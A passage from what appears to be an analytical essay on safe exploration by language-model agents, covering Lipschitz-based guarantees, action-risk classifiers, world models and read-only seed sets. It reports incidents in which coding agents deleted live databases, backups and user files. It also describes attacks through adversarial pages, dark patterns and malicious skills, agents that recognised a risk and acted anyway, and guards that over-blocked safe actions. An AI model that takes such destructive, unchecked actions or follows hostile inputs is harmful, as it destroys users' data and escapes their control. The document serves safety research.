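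Some researchers look for safe regions inside the language model itself. The best-developed example is *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which shares an author, Krause, with the SafeMDP paper. Its method, Safety Polytope, converts the model's internal numbers at the end of a text into a list of features f. It then learns several linear conditions of the form φ · f ≤ ξ from texts people have labelled safe or unsafe. The texts that satisfy all the conditions form a polytope, a region with flat faces. If the model's internal numbers leave this region while it is writing, the method adjusts them slightly to bring them back inside. On three models, the polytope classified 84% to 91% of test cases correctly.

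*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) refined the approach by training a separate set of conditions for each category of harm, such as violence, drugs or hate speech. With better features, two conditions were enough for 12 of the 14 categories. Accuracy on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B ranged from about 95% to 99% in the 13 categories with results.

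These results concern the model and what it writes. In the decision process that Chen and colleagues define, the state is the text so far, an action is the next word, and the transition appends that word to the text, so the process does not include the company's disk. The labels record whether a text is harmful to read or answer, and the command `rm -rf build /*` contains no violence or hate speech. High accuracy also does not guarantee safety, because there is no limit on how unsafe the misclassified cases can be.

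A proof that the language model is itself Lipschitz continuous would have a similar limitation. Suppose the model gives each command a safety score that differs from the true safety by at most η, and that the score changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ K · d(s, s′) + 2η.

We can therefore use the model's smoothness to bound how fast true safety changes only if we also know η, the model's worst error. For the two `build` commands, smoothness is a defect. If the score changes by only 0.1 between them while true safety changes by 2, the model must be wrong by at least 0.95 about one of them.

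### Distance by outcome

A better metric would compare what the commands do. The agent could predict the files that each command would leave behind and count the differences. The two `build` commands would then be very far apart, and the two ways of deleting the folder would be at distance zero.

Measuring how far apart two situations are by counting the files that differ treats all files alike. By that measure, deleting 40,000 temporary files is a much larger change than deleting the only copy of last year's invoices. The metric has to give the invoices more weight, and whoever sets the weights has to know which files matter, which is much of what the agent was supposed to find out. A file count also misses changes that leave every file in place, such as making a private folder public, which alters a single setting.

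Under this solution, an agent that could predict exactly what `compact` would do, and knew how much each file mattered, would also not need a metric, because it could judge the outcome directly. If its predictions are uncertain, so are the distances, and the theorem does not account for that uncertainty.

### States that look alike

Unlike in the cases so far, two different states can be zero distance apart when the agent sees only part of the state. Suppose a test database and a live one produce the same observation, but resetting the test database has a safety of 1 and resetting the live one has a safety of −1. The distance between the observations is zero, so Lipschitz continuity would require equal safety values, and no L can satisfy it. Any safety estimate based only on the observation is the same for both databases, so it is wrong by at least 1 for at least one of them.

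The agent could use expected safety instead. If it believes that the database is live with probability 0.1, the expected safety of a reset is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0. But one such reset in ten would destroy live data, and SafeMDP guarantees that every state the agent enters is safe, not just that they are safe on average.

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost a live database through this kind of confusion. The developer had given Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 access to the database of a personal website. In a post partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complained that the agent wiped everything within ten minutes, although weaker models had worked on the same project without doing so. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) describes the steps in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed.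 I am to blame"). The agent was repairing the database's structure with a program called Prisma. One Prisma command takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable database that Prisma empties and rebuilds to compare structures. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied all 22 of its tables, including those for users and reviews. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

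The two databases in this case were different. The agent had the live database's address but assigned it the wrong role, and a check might have prevented the loss. Still, the command has the same form with either kind of address, and an address may not show whether anyone depends on the data. The weaker models had worked on the project without incident, but that didn't help either, because the danger lay in a command they may never have run.

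In a case from September 2026, safe and unsafe actions came closer to being truly indistinguishable. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a user had told the coding agent Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The copy was connected to the original by a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, and the agent deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. Its instructions named the right folder, but a path through the junction starts inside the test copy, so it looks like a path to test files.

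The difference between real and disposable resources can also lie outside the system that the agent is changing. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and a database with years of course data because of a small mistake in setting up a new laptop. Claude Code was supposed to remove duplicates, but the mistake caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real.

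The same folder can also appear under two names. In August 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that had apparently expected a Windows path beginning `C:\Users\` but saw the same location in Unix style, as `/c/Users/`. The agent mistook the folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place and deleted the user's entire profile.

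An agent can reduce this problem by looking more closely before it acts, for example by checking where a folder really leads or querying a database for when somebody last logged in. Each check separates some states that had looked the same. But the agent has to suspect that there is something to check, and companies often fill test databases with copies of real data to make tests realistic, which removes many of the visible differences.

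### Harm without warning

The rover can measure a slope getting steeper. Dijkstra observed that in most machines people grow up with, small changes have small effects. Pressing a pencil slightly harder, for example, makes the line slightly thicker. Someone who has tried a hammer on the smallest and largest nails in a range will trust it on those in between. SafeMDP similarly infers the safety of nearby states from measured ones. However, as the calculation for all-or-nothing hazards showed, it certifies nothing if safety drops from 1 to −1 in a single step.

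Deletion often turns a safe situation into a disaster in one step. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company founder posting as lifeof_jer reported in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* adds that the agent had decided by itself to fix mismatched login details in a test environment. The risk to the database did not rise gradually while the agent worked on the login details. A person deleting a database through a website typically has to confirm several times and perhaps type the word "DELETE". Like GNU's extra option, those prompts add steps before the disaster, but the agent's request needed none of them.

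An agent may also have no safety signal to measure. SafeMDP's agent gets a reading of r(s) in every state it visits, so a value close to the threshold is a warning. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, though they allow that someone may occasionally notice a close call. For example, a storage command that succeeds prints the same message whether the files had three backups or none, so the message doesn't show how risky the command was.

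Some digital harms build up gradually. A disk fills, a bill rises, and a server often slows down before it fails. Refunds can be compared by amount and batches of emails by count, and a small error in either usually does little damage. An agent that has safely sent ten emails has some reason to expect that sending eleven will be safe too. The similarity assumption is about as plausible here as it is for a physical machine.

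Even a numerical setting can change abruptly in effect, though. Suppose "Apply retention policy" deletes files older than a chosen number of days. Changing 90 to 89 removes one more day's files, but changing 1 to 0 might delete everything, or nothing if the program uses 0 to mean "no limit", as many do.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An agent that browses the web reads pages written by other people, some of whom may want it to do damage. A true Lipschitz bound would hold even against these attackers, because it covers every state within the certified radius, including the worst. But an L estimated from ordinary examples, or an embedding trained on them, may be right for nearly all nearby inputs and still be wrong for a few, and an attacker will look for those.

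Suppose a metric is wrong about one nearby page in a thousand. The agent runs a 0.1% risk on a random nearby page. But an attacker who can privately test 5,000 random variations has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of finding one that works, and needs to publish only that one.

Plaut and colleagues make the difference precise with a number σ between 0 and 1, which limits how far the environment can concentrate on particular states. If a set of states has probability q under some fixed baseline distribution, the environment can choose a state in that set with probability at most q/σ. With q = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, the one-in-a-thousand error could come up 10% of the time. An attacker who writes the exact text of a page corresponds to σ = 0, where there is no limit. Some of the paper's results also cover that case, but they still require correct distances. Uehara and colleagues leave deliberate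 attacks to future work and test their classifier only on texts like those it learned from.

### Can a better encoding solve the problem?

Plaut and colleagues have a serious answer to examples like the extra space. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and they assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Formally,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

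where μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π(s) is the action the mentor would take there. Both terms on the left concern the same state s. One uses the mentor's advice for s, and the other uses advice borrowed from s′. This asks for less than Lipschitz continuity does. A state may be far more dangerous than its neighbour, as long as the same action is right in both.

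They illustrate the assumption with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would violate local generalization. But a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar and put them far apart. By the same reasoning, a good encoding would put `build/*` far from `build /*`, and a live database far from a test one.

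The agent only needs to find out how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in which it has already asked for help, and it asks again if the distance is large. It doesn't need to have this encoding or know L. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), likewise requires only that some suitable encoding exist. Plaut and colleagues also point out that people routinely transfer knowledge between similar situations. They prove that without local generalization it can be impossible to avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class, so anyone who rejects the assumption needs something to replace it.

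A suitable encoding always exists, however, so requiring one rules nothing out, just as requiring Lipschitz continuity rules nothing out on a finite set. One such encoding represents each state by the action the mentor would take in it, with different actions at least one unit apart. If two states have the same mentor action, the left side of the inequality is zero. If they have different actions, the left side is at most 1, because μ is a probability, while the distance is at least 1. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1 in any environment and for any mentor. But to measure distances in this encoding, the agent would already have to know whether the mentor would take the same action in both states.

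The remaining difficulty is measuring the distance between situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs to measure it perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and say that building one is a major open problem. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, so their argument doesn't cover different states that look alike to the agent.

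The reply isn't circular, because an encoding doesn't have to contain the answer to every safety question. An engineer can know that a difference matters without knowing which side of it is dangerous. For example, the engineer can require the agent to treat two commands as far apart whenever they affect different folders or databases, or whenever one of them affects data that has no backup. This takes much less knowledge than listing all the safe commands. Separating too many states is also a minor mistake, since it only makes the agent ask too often.

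The encoding must still include every difference that matters, because the agent could destroy the database if one is missing. For familiar commands, engineers know most of these differences from their own experience and from other people's accidents. The encoding is least reliable for new commands, which are the ones the agent most needs it for. For `compact`, nobody has told the agent whether a file's age or format matters, or whether it matters that the payroll program has the file open.

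### Reading and writing

Engineers can fairly easily distinguish actions that change the environment from actions that only fetch information. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this distinction matters on τ-Bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. For each run, they counted the actions of each kind and compared each count with that of a successful reference run. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each extra difference in either count affected the odds of success.

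| Model | Tasks | Fall in odds per difference in environment-changing actions | Fall in odds per difference in other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 would otherwise complete an airline task with a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1). One difference in the number of environment-changing actions cuts the probability to about 14% (odds of 0.16 to 1), while one difference in the number of lookups only cuts it to about 76%. Two runs with almost identical steps can therefore end very differently, depending largely on which kind of step differs.

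The study measures task failure rather than harm, so forgetting to change a seat and cancelling the wrong flight both count as failures. The regression also counts actions regardless of what they do, so the count is the same whether a run cancels the right booking or the wrong one. τ-Bench scores success largely by comparing the final database with the correct one, so it is unsurprising that unneeded changes lead to failure.

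Even so, the distinction is a useful, if coarse, encoding. An engineer could assume a small L among actions that only read and make no such assumption about actions that write. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard, also called SABER, on a similar idea. A second language model checks whether each proposed action would change the environment. If so, it reminds the agent of the relevant rules and prompts the user to confirm the action. Only 14% to 18% of all steps changed the environment, so the user has to confirm about one step in six. The full system, which also removes stale material from the agent's history, improved Qwen3-Thinking's results by 19.7% on a corrected version of the airline tasks and by 10.8% on the retail tasks. A simulated user gave the confirmations in these tests.

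The second model can sort the actions because their names and descriptions show what they do. For example, it can tell that `cancel_reservation` changes something and `get_reservation_details` doesn't. It would have to predict the effect of `compact` before it could sort it.

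## Predicting the consequences of actions not yet tried

People who have never deleted an online account still know what a "Delete account" button does. They know it from the label, from what others have told them and from using other websites, rather than from pressing nearby buttons and noticing that things got slightly worse. A language model has been trained on far more text about such actions than any person has read. Perhaps an agent built on one can therefore predict what an action would do and avoid the harmful ones, without needing a metric or smoothness.

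Predicting consequences is the best answer to the problem that similar actions can differ sharply in safety. A model that understands the command line can tell that `rm -rf build /*` is disastrous without inferring anything from the harmless `rm -rf build/*`, so the abrupt drop in safety between them doesn't matter. Software is also easier to predict than Martian terrain, because people design it for others to use and write labels and manuals so that users can foresee what it will do.

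Written guidance helps agents. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 desktop tasks. Within a limit of 50 steps, the success rate of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 34.5% to 45.6%, and that of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 44.9% to 51.7%. The newer Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 65.7% to 68.2%, perhaps because it had already learned more of what the tutorials explained. These results show that agents can use documentation for steps they have not tried, though the figures measure success rather than safety.

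### No margin of error

SafeMDP's certification rule has a counterpart for predictions. If a model's predicted safety p(s) is never wrong by more than η, the agent can certify any state for which

p(s) − η ≥ h.

The rule is sound because the true safety, r(s), is at least the predicted safety, p(s), minus η. The rule doesn't depend on how close an action is to those already tried, so it can certify an action unlike anything the agent has done before. For example, if the threshold is 0 and η is 0.5, a predicted safety of 0.8 is enough to certify an action, because its true safety is at least 0.3.

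However, nobody knows η, and one confident mistake can make the rule useless. If safety lies between −1 and 1, and the model predicts 1 for a single command whose true safety is −1, then η is 2 and the rule certifies nothing. A test can measure how often a model is wrong on the test's examples, but it can't bound the model's error on the next command. SafeMDP's allowance for error, L · d, shrinks as the agent stays closer to what it has measured. A language model's errors need not shrink this way, since it may be right about an obscure command and wrong about a familiar button on an unusual website.

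Prediction also relies on its own similarity assumption, that this website uses words as other websites do. This is nearly always true for "Delete account" but much less clear for `compact`. The `compact` command in the database MongoDB releases unused disk space, while compaction in CouchDB, another database, also discards old versions of documents. The company's engineers could have meant either of these or something else.

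### WebGuard

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, measured how well models predict the risk of actions on real websites. Their dataset contains 4,939 actions on 193 websites in 22 domains. For each one, the model sees the webpage and a proposed action, such as a click on a particular button, and must choose one of three risk levels:

- Safe actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo immediately, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
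- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
- High-risk actions have significant or irreversible consequences, and may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review and deleting an account.

The high-risk label means that somebody should review the action before the agent takes it. The action isn't necessarily a mistake, since the user may well want the email sent.

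Trained annotators, who had all passed a qualification test, spent up to an hour on each website looking for every action that changed something. They recorded each action with a screenshot and a risk level, and treated everything else on the page as safe by default. Three reviewers checked the results. Annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't judge its risk otherwise, and could then correct the label. Many of the labels are therefore human predictions rather than observed outcomes. This is understandable, because testing every action would have meant deleting real accounts and sending real emails.

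Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,982 of the actions and divided the rest into four test sets. The first contains new actions on websites that appear in the training data. The second contains new websites in familiar domains. The third contains two whole domains, social and entertainment sites, that were kept out of the training data. The fourth contains 15 rarely visited websites, and a language model's pretraining data probably includes little about them.

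Without this training, the leading models of mid-2025 did poorly. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, 57.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among the more accurate, but it recognised only 26% to 51% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether it saw a screenshot or a text version of the page. The paper's abstract says all these models scored below 60% on both accuracy and high-risk recall (the share of high-risk actions a model recognises), but GPT-4o-mini had higher recall in one of its two input formats. In that format it recognised 64% to 80% of high-risk actions, but no more than 22% of low-risk ones.

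Training on the labelled examples made a large difference. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads screenshots.

| Test set | Actions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | High-risk recall before | High-risk recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions, familiar websites | 495 | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New websites, familiar domains | 650 | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
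| New domains | 1,669 | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |
| Rarely visited websites | 143 | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |

The paper's abstract summarises this as a rise in accuracy from 37% to 80% and in high-risk recall from 20% to 76%, while its introduction puts the final recall at over 80%. Both recall figures fit the table, where recall averages 81.6% across the four test sets, or about 76% when they are weighted by size.

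At 76% recall, 24 of every 100 high-risk actions pass without a warning, and 33 do in new domains. If warnings were independent, an agent that took ten high-risk actions would have about a 6% chance (0.76¹⁰) of being warned about all ten. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall intolerable where money or legal commitments are at stake, because one risky action in 20 would still get through.

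The errors also don't increase steadily with distance from the training data. Recall is lowest in new domains, as expected, but it is higher on new websites than on familiar ones. We can't derive an L from these results or use them to predict which websites a user should distrust.

In one recurring error, the trained model labelled a click on a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although on that website the button only led to the next page of the booking process. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the button's wording rather than an understanding of what the click would do.

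### Newer models

The models WebGuard tested are now old. Later tests found similar weaknesses in newer models, but their scores aren't directly comparable with WebGuard's because the tasks differ.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, asked three models from late 2025 to classify 324 desktop actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy was 79.9%, GPT-5.1's was 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 60.2%. Claude recognised 48% of the unsafe actions. Gemini made no errors on steps from ordinary tasks, but all three models did worse on the 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had altered the computer's contents so that an easy route to the goal would do damage. Their accuracy on these was between 43% and 57%. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites.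 The instruction is the same as in the harmless version, and the danger comes entirely from the other entries in the history.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had Gemini check each step of an agent working on 45 of these altered tasks. Without the checks, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and did damage while completing the other 17. With them, it again completed 28 safely and did damage in 15, and the other two runs stopped because Gemini kept rejecting the agent's proposals.

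*SeerGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 0.727 on questions about what a mobile phone's next screen would show, while people scored 0.832. The model recognised 58.8% of the 102 unsafe cases in a separate test. These results suggest that a model can predict the next screen fairly well and still miss many dangers.

An agent can also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gives agents third-party "skills", add-ons that can lead them into risky actions. Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of the risk in about 78% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 17%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 73% and 27%. One of the benchmark's categories of behaviour covers agents that recognise the risk and still carry out the action, which better predictions would not prevent.

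A model that seems to predict an action's consequences may only be reacting to surface features. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) compares how often models blocked safe actions with and without a particular marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239 of 321 actions with the marker and 2 of 547 without it. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 19 with the marker and 2 without it. The comparison doesn't prove that the marker caused the blocking, because the two groups of actions may differ in other ways, but the gap for Haiku is very large.

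Other mistakes come from looking at one step at a time. Of the unsafe cases that the trained guard in *StepGuard* (2026) missed, 17.5% involved misunderstood or maliciously used tools, and another 17.5% involved risk spread over several steps.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, which lets an agent consider several steps before taking any. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the interaction so far and the agent's proposed action. The prediction might be the page that follows a click or the text that a terminal prints after a command. An agent with such a model could try `compact` in simulation without risking any invoices. However, the simulation would show what the world model predicts for a command with that name, which may differ from what the real `compact` does.

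The first world models for web agents, WebDreamer and WMA (both 2024), predicted the results of candidate actions so that the agent could choose among them. WebEvolver (2025) also used its world model to generate training data. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe in *SafePred* that research on these models focused on completing tasks and paid little attention to safety.

#### Anticipating pitfalls

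Predicting the next page is of limited use even for completing tasks. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) left the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged and trained a smaller model to comment on each action before the agent took it. They varied how far ahead the smaller model predicted and compared the results on the benchmarks WebArena-Lite (165 web tasks) and ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of science experiments).

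| What the world model predicted | WebArena-Lite success | ScienceWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (agent alone) | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| The next observation | 73.1% | 58.5% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| The whole rest of the task | 71.1% | 65.6% |

The differences on WebArena-Lite are small enough to be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues also found that, in a sample of comments that changed the agent's decision, 76.8% warned that the action would fail or make no progress, compared with 29.0% of comments that did not change it.

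Their final system therefore warns the agent only when it predicts a pitfall. To train it, they ran the agent three times on each training task. Another language model compared successful and failed runs of the same task, marked the steps where the failed run went wrong and wrote a warning for each. They then used reinforcement learning to reward warnings that led to success. With this system, the agent completed 80.4% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite and 78.9% on ScienceWorld. The warnings also helped other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

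This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict problems in a particular environment. But the model learned from agents' earlier failures in that environment, in simulations where failing did no harm. The company has only one live storage system and can't collect failed runs on it. And a "pitfall" here is anything that stops the agent from finishing its task, whether or not it causes damage.

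#### Editing the agent's next step

The world model in *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a proposed step will affect progress on the task. It doesn't predict observations, because search results and program outputs depend on details unavailable to the model. It labels a step critical if it closes an important gap, exploratory if it reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea, and noisy if it is likely to be unproductive. If it labels a step noisy, it rewrites the agent's reasoning and action, and the agent carries out the new action.

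On 3,000 test decisions, the model scored 70.5% on macro-F1 (an average over the three labels, where 100% is perfect). The best of five other models, which included GPT-5.5, scored 59.9%. When the system edited the steps of an agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.1% to 48.3%.

These labels describe how useful a step is. A step that violates the task's constraints can count as noisy, but otherwise a harmful step may look productive. Running `compact` to see whether it frees the disk is plausible and would reduce uncertainty, so the system could well label it exploratory and let it through. The system also runs its rewritten actions in the real environment without judging them again.

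#### World models for safety

Chen and colleagues designed SafePred specifically to prevent harm. In their motivating example, an agent gets a program running by changing the computer's main version of Python, which breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred's world model is a language model that receives a list of safety rules along with the current screen and the proposed action. It predicts the action's immediate result and longer-term effect, and identifies any rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent must propose another action and revise its plan.

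SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on the safety benchmark OS-Harm, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another, WASP. A language model judged whether the agent had complied, so the true error rate may differ from the 1% to 2% implied by these figures.

SafePred's near-perfect scores on its own benchmarks did not carry over to websites that try to mislead their users. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested SafePred on shopping, news and other sites with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In tests with one dark pattern at a time, the unwanted outcome occurred in 29.5% of runs without any defence and 28.4% with SafePred. On WebDecept, a separate set of shopping tasks, the rate was 37.5% without SafePred and slightly worse with it, at 38.1%. Yang and colleagues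 were promoting a rival method and had to adapt SafePred to their tests, so another team might have got better results with it. Still, SafePred's benchmark scores did not bound its errors on these sites.

Yang and colleagues' main example is another "Checkout" button. The user has asked for a product, and clicking "Checkout" is the right way to buy it, but the website has added a warranty to the order. WebGuard's model overestimated the risk because of the word "Checkout", whereas here the risk comes from the added warranty. Their method, Veer, looks for the part of the page that would cause the unauthorised outcome and plans how to change it, for instance by removing the warranty, before letting the agent continue. Veer cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 29.5% to 4.5% in the tests with single patterns and from 37.5% to 0.3% on WebDecept. It also checks after every step that the page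 has changed as predicted, and makes a new plan if it hasn't. That works for a warranty, which the agent can still remove, but the check would come too late after an irreversible step.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster system, which compresses the run so far into a short list of numbers and uses them to predict risk in about 25 milliseconds. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe runs from existing datasets, but its safety rate was 72.92% when it guarded live agents. Lin and colleagues set its thresholds using safe runs, a method that can limit false alarms but not missed hazards.

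### When the prediction is right

Nguyen and colleagues found that even a perfect world model can add little. In their experiment, an agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge, which was the same language model in a different role, picked one. For some runs, they replaced the world model's predictions with the actions' real outcomes. They saved the state of the virtual machine, tried each action, took screenshots of what followed for up to three steps and restored the machine. Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in 57.4% of tasks with a tutorial but no view of the outcomes, and in 57.5% to 58.0% with the real screenshots. The main obstacle was that the model often couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the task was going well or was already complete.

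This experiment also measured only task success, and a stronger judge might make better use of the same screenshots. But partial observability remains a problem for safety, because even a perfect picture of the screen after `compact` might show a half-empty disk and a success message whether or not the invoices had survived.

Predicting only the most likely outcome can also hide an unlikely disaster. Suppose that `compact` has a 95% chance of freeing space harmlessly and a 5% chance of erasing the archive. A world model that always predicts a tidy disk on the next screen will be right 19 times out of 20. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) identifies this problem in planners that work from images rather than language. They score each plan as if it could have only one outcome, so they overlook the chance that the agent will fall and never reach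 its goal. They also score plans by how near the agent gets to the goal, so an agent that has fallen close to it can score better than one taking a safe detour. The paper proposes weighting every outcome by its probability and letting the plan branch according to what the agent observes. Applying this to `compact` would still require someone to estimate the chance that it erases the archive.

### Rare harm

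Most results for world models report how many tasks were completed, a measure that can miss harm entirely. In OSGuard, the unguarded agent reached its nominal goal in all 45 altered tasks, including the 17 in which it did damage, so the original scoring would have counted every run as a success.

The tests are also too small to reveal rare accidents. If an agent destroys something important in one task in a thousand, a single pass through WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks has about an 85% chance (0.999¹⁶⁵) of including no such accident. At 100 tasks a day, the same agent would cause one every ten days on average.

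## Whether there is a known safe place to start

Any prediction can be wrong, so an agent that explores needs a safe place to start from and return to. SafeMDP's proof requires a seed set in which every state is safe and the agent can get from each state to any other without leaving the set. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless without such a set. An engineer can provide one for a rover by parking it on level ground. For a language-model agent, the four obvious candidates are doing nothing, only reading, working in a sandbox, and behaving as the trained model usually does.

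### Doing nothing

A single safe state is enough for the proof if some action leads back to it. An agent that waits can't delete anything, but waiting leads back to the same state only if nothing else changes in the meantime.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed. If the agent refuses to steer, its inaction can cause a crash. In their driving simulation the car moves at 10 metres per second, so an obstacle 26 metres straight ahead leaves the agent 2.6 seconds to turn.

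They define safety by looking at everything that follows from a state. A margin function ℓ gives the distance from failure, such as the gap between the car and the nearest obstacle, or the amount by which a bank balance exceeds the user's monthly cost of living. The value of a state s is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

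A state is safe if V(s) ≥ 0. The car in the example is in a safe state because it can still turn. Doing nothing can serve as a seed only if the margin stays at or above zero when the agent always waits. This is a stricter condition, and the car does not meet it.

Office work has slower versions of the same problem. If the company has asked its agent to renew a web address before it expires, waiting does no harm until the deadline, but after that the website may go offline. Stopping halfway through a job can also be worse than never starting. If an agent stops while reorganising the invoices, the payroll program may be unable to find files the agent has already moved.

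Doing nothing is therefore safest before the agent has taken on the job, while a person is still responsible for it. The agent also learns nothing about `compact` if it does nothing.

### Reading only

Reading gives the agent information and seems to leave everything as it was. The web's designers meant reading to work this way. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, calls a type of request safe if it doesn't alter the state of the server. GET, which browsers use to fetch pages, is defined as safe. Browsers rely on this when they load pages in advance, as do search engines when they crawl the web. But the server software can't enforce the rule. MDN explains that whoever writes the website's application has to make sure a GET request doesn't, for example, place an order.

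Fetching a link in an email can accidentally unsubscribe the recipient from a mailing list. Mailing lists often put an unsubscribe link in a message's header, and anti-spam software often fetches every link there automatically. The sender can't tell whether a person or a program made the request. Senders added a confirmation page to prevent accidental unsubscriptions, according to a document Levine wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards.

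In a 2002 discussion of web standards, one participant wrote that much of the web's usefulness depends on people and agents being able to explore it safely, visiting a page and coming back. Masinter (2002) replied that the server, not the type of request, ultimately determines whether a request is safe. He mentioned a proposal to let servers declare this in their responses, and observed that most uses required the information only after the request. That would be too late for an exploring agent, which needs to know whether a request is safe before sending it.

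The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets developers make such declarations in advance by labeling a tool as read-only. The label is only a hint, and programs must not rely on it unless it comes from a trusted server. The default is to assume that an unlabeled tool changes things, possibly destructively. This is a sensible way to treat `compact` until one of the company's engineers labels it, after which the agent depends on that engineer being right.

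Even a request that changes nothing on the server affects what the agent does next, because the agent reads the response. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, both without web pages and after the models had fetched real pages on the topic. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score rose from 1.80 without pages to 2.66 with them, and the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

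No attacker had tampered with the pages, and many of them argued against the behaviour in question.

| What the model read | Average harmfulness of its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A relevant page opposing the behaviour | 2.25 |
| A relevant neutral page | 2.71 |
| A relevant page enabling the behaviour | 2.91 |

Pages with warnings raised the average by 25%, and the increase appeared in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues suspect that a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has, since the harmful details in the answers were often absent from the page. The average also depended on timing, and was 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

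The effect was much smaller on most of the commercial models tested, all now old. Pages with warnings raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Pages that differ in their attitude to a behaviour may also differ in length or authority, which could explain part of the gradient. The scores measure what models write in response to harmful requests, so they don't show that reading such pages makes an agent destructive when its user asks it to tidy a disk.

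An agent may be less safe after reading a page than before, so each state in the seed set would have to include the agent's memory. Closing the page doesn't restore that memory to what it was before the agent read it. Starting a new session might, if the agent has saved no notes.

### A sandbox

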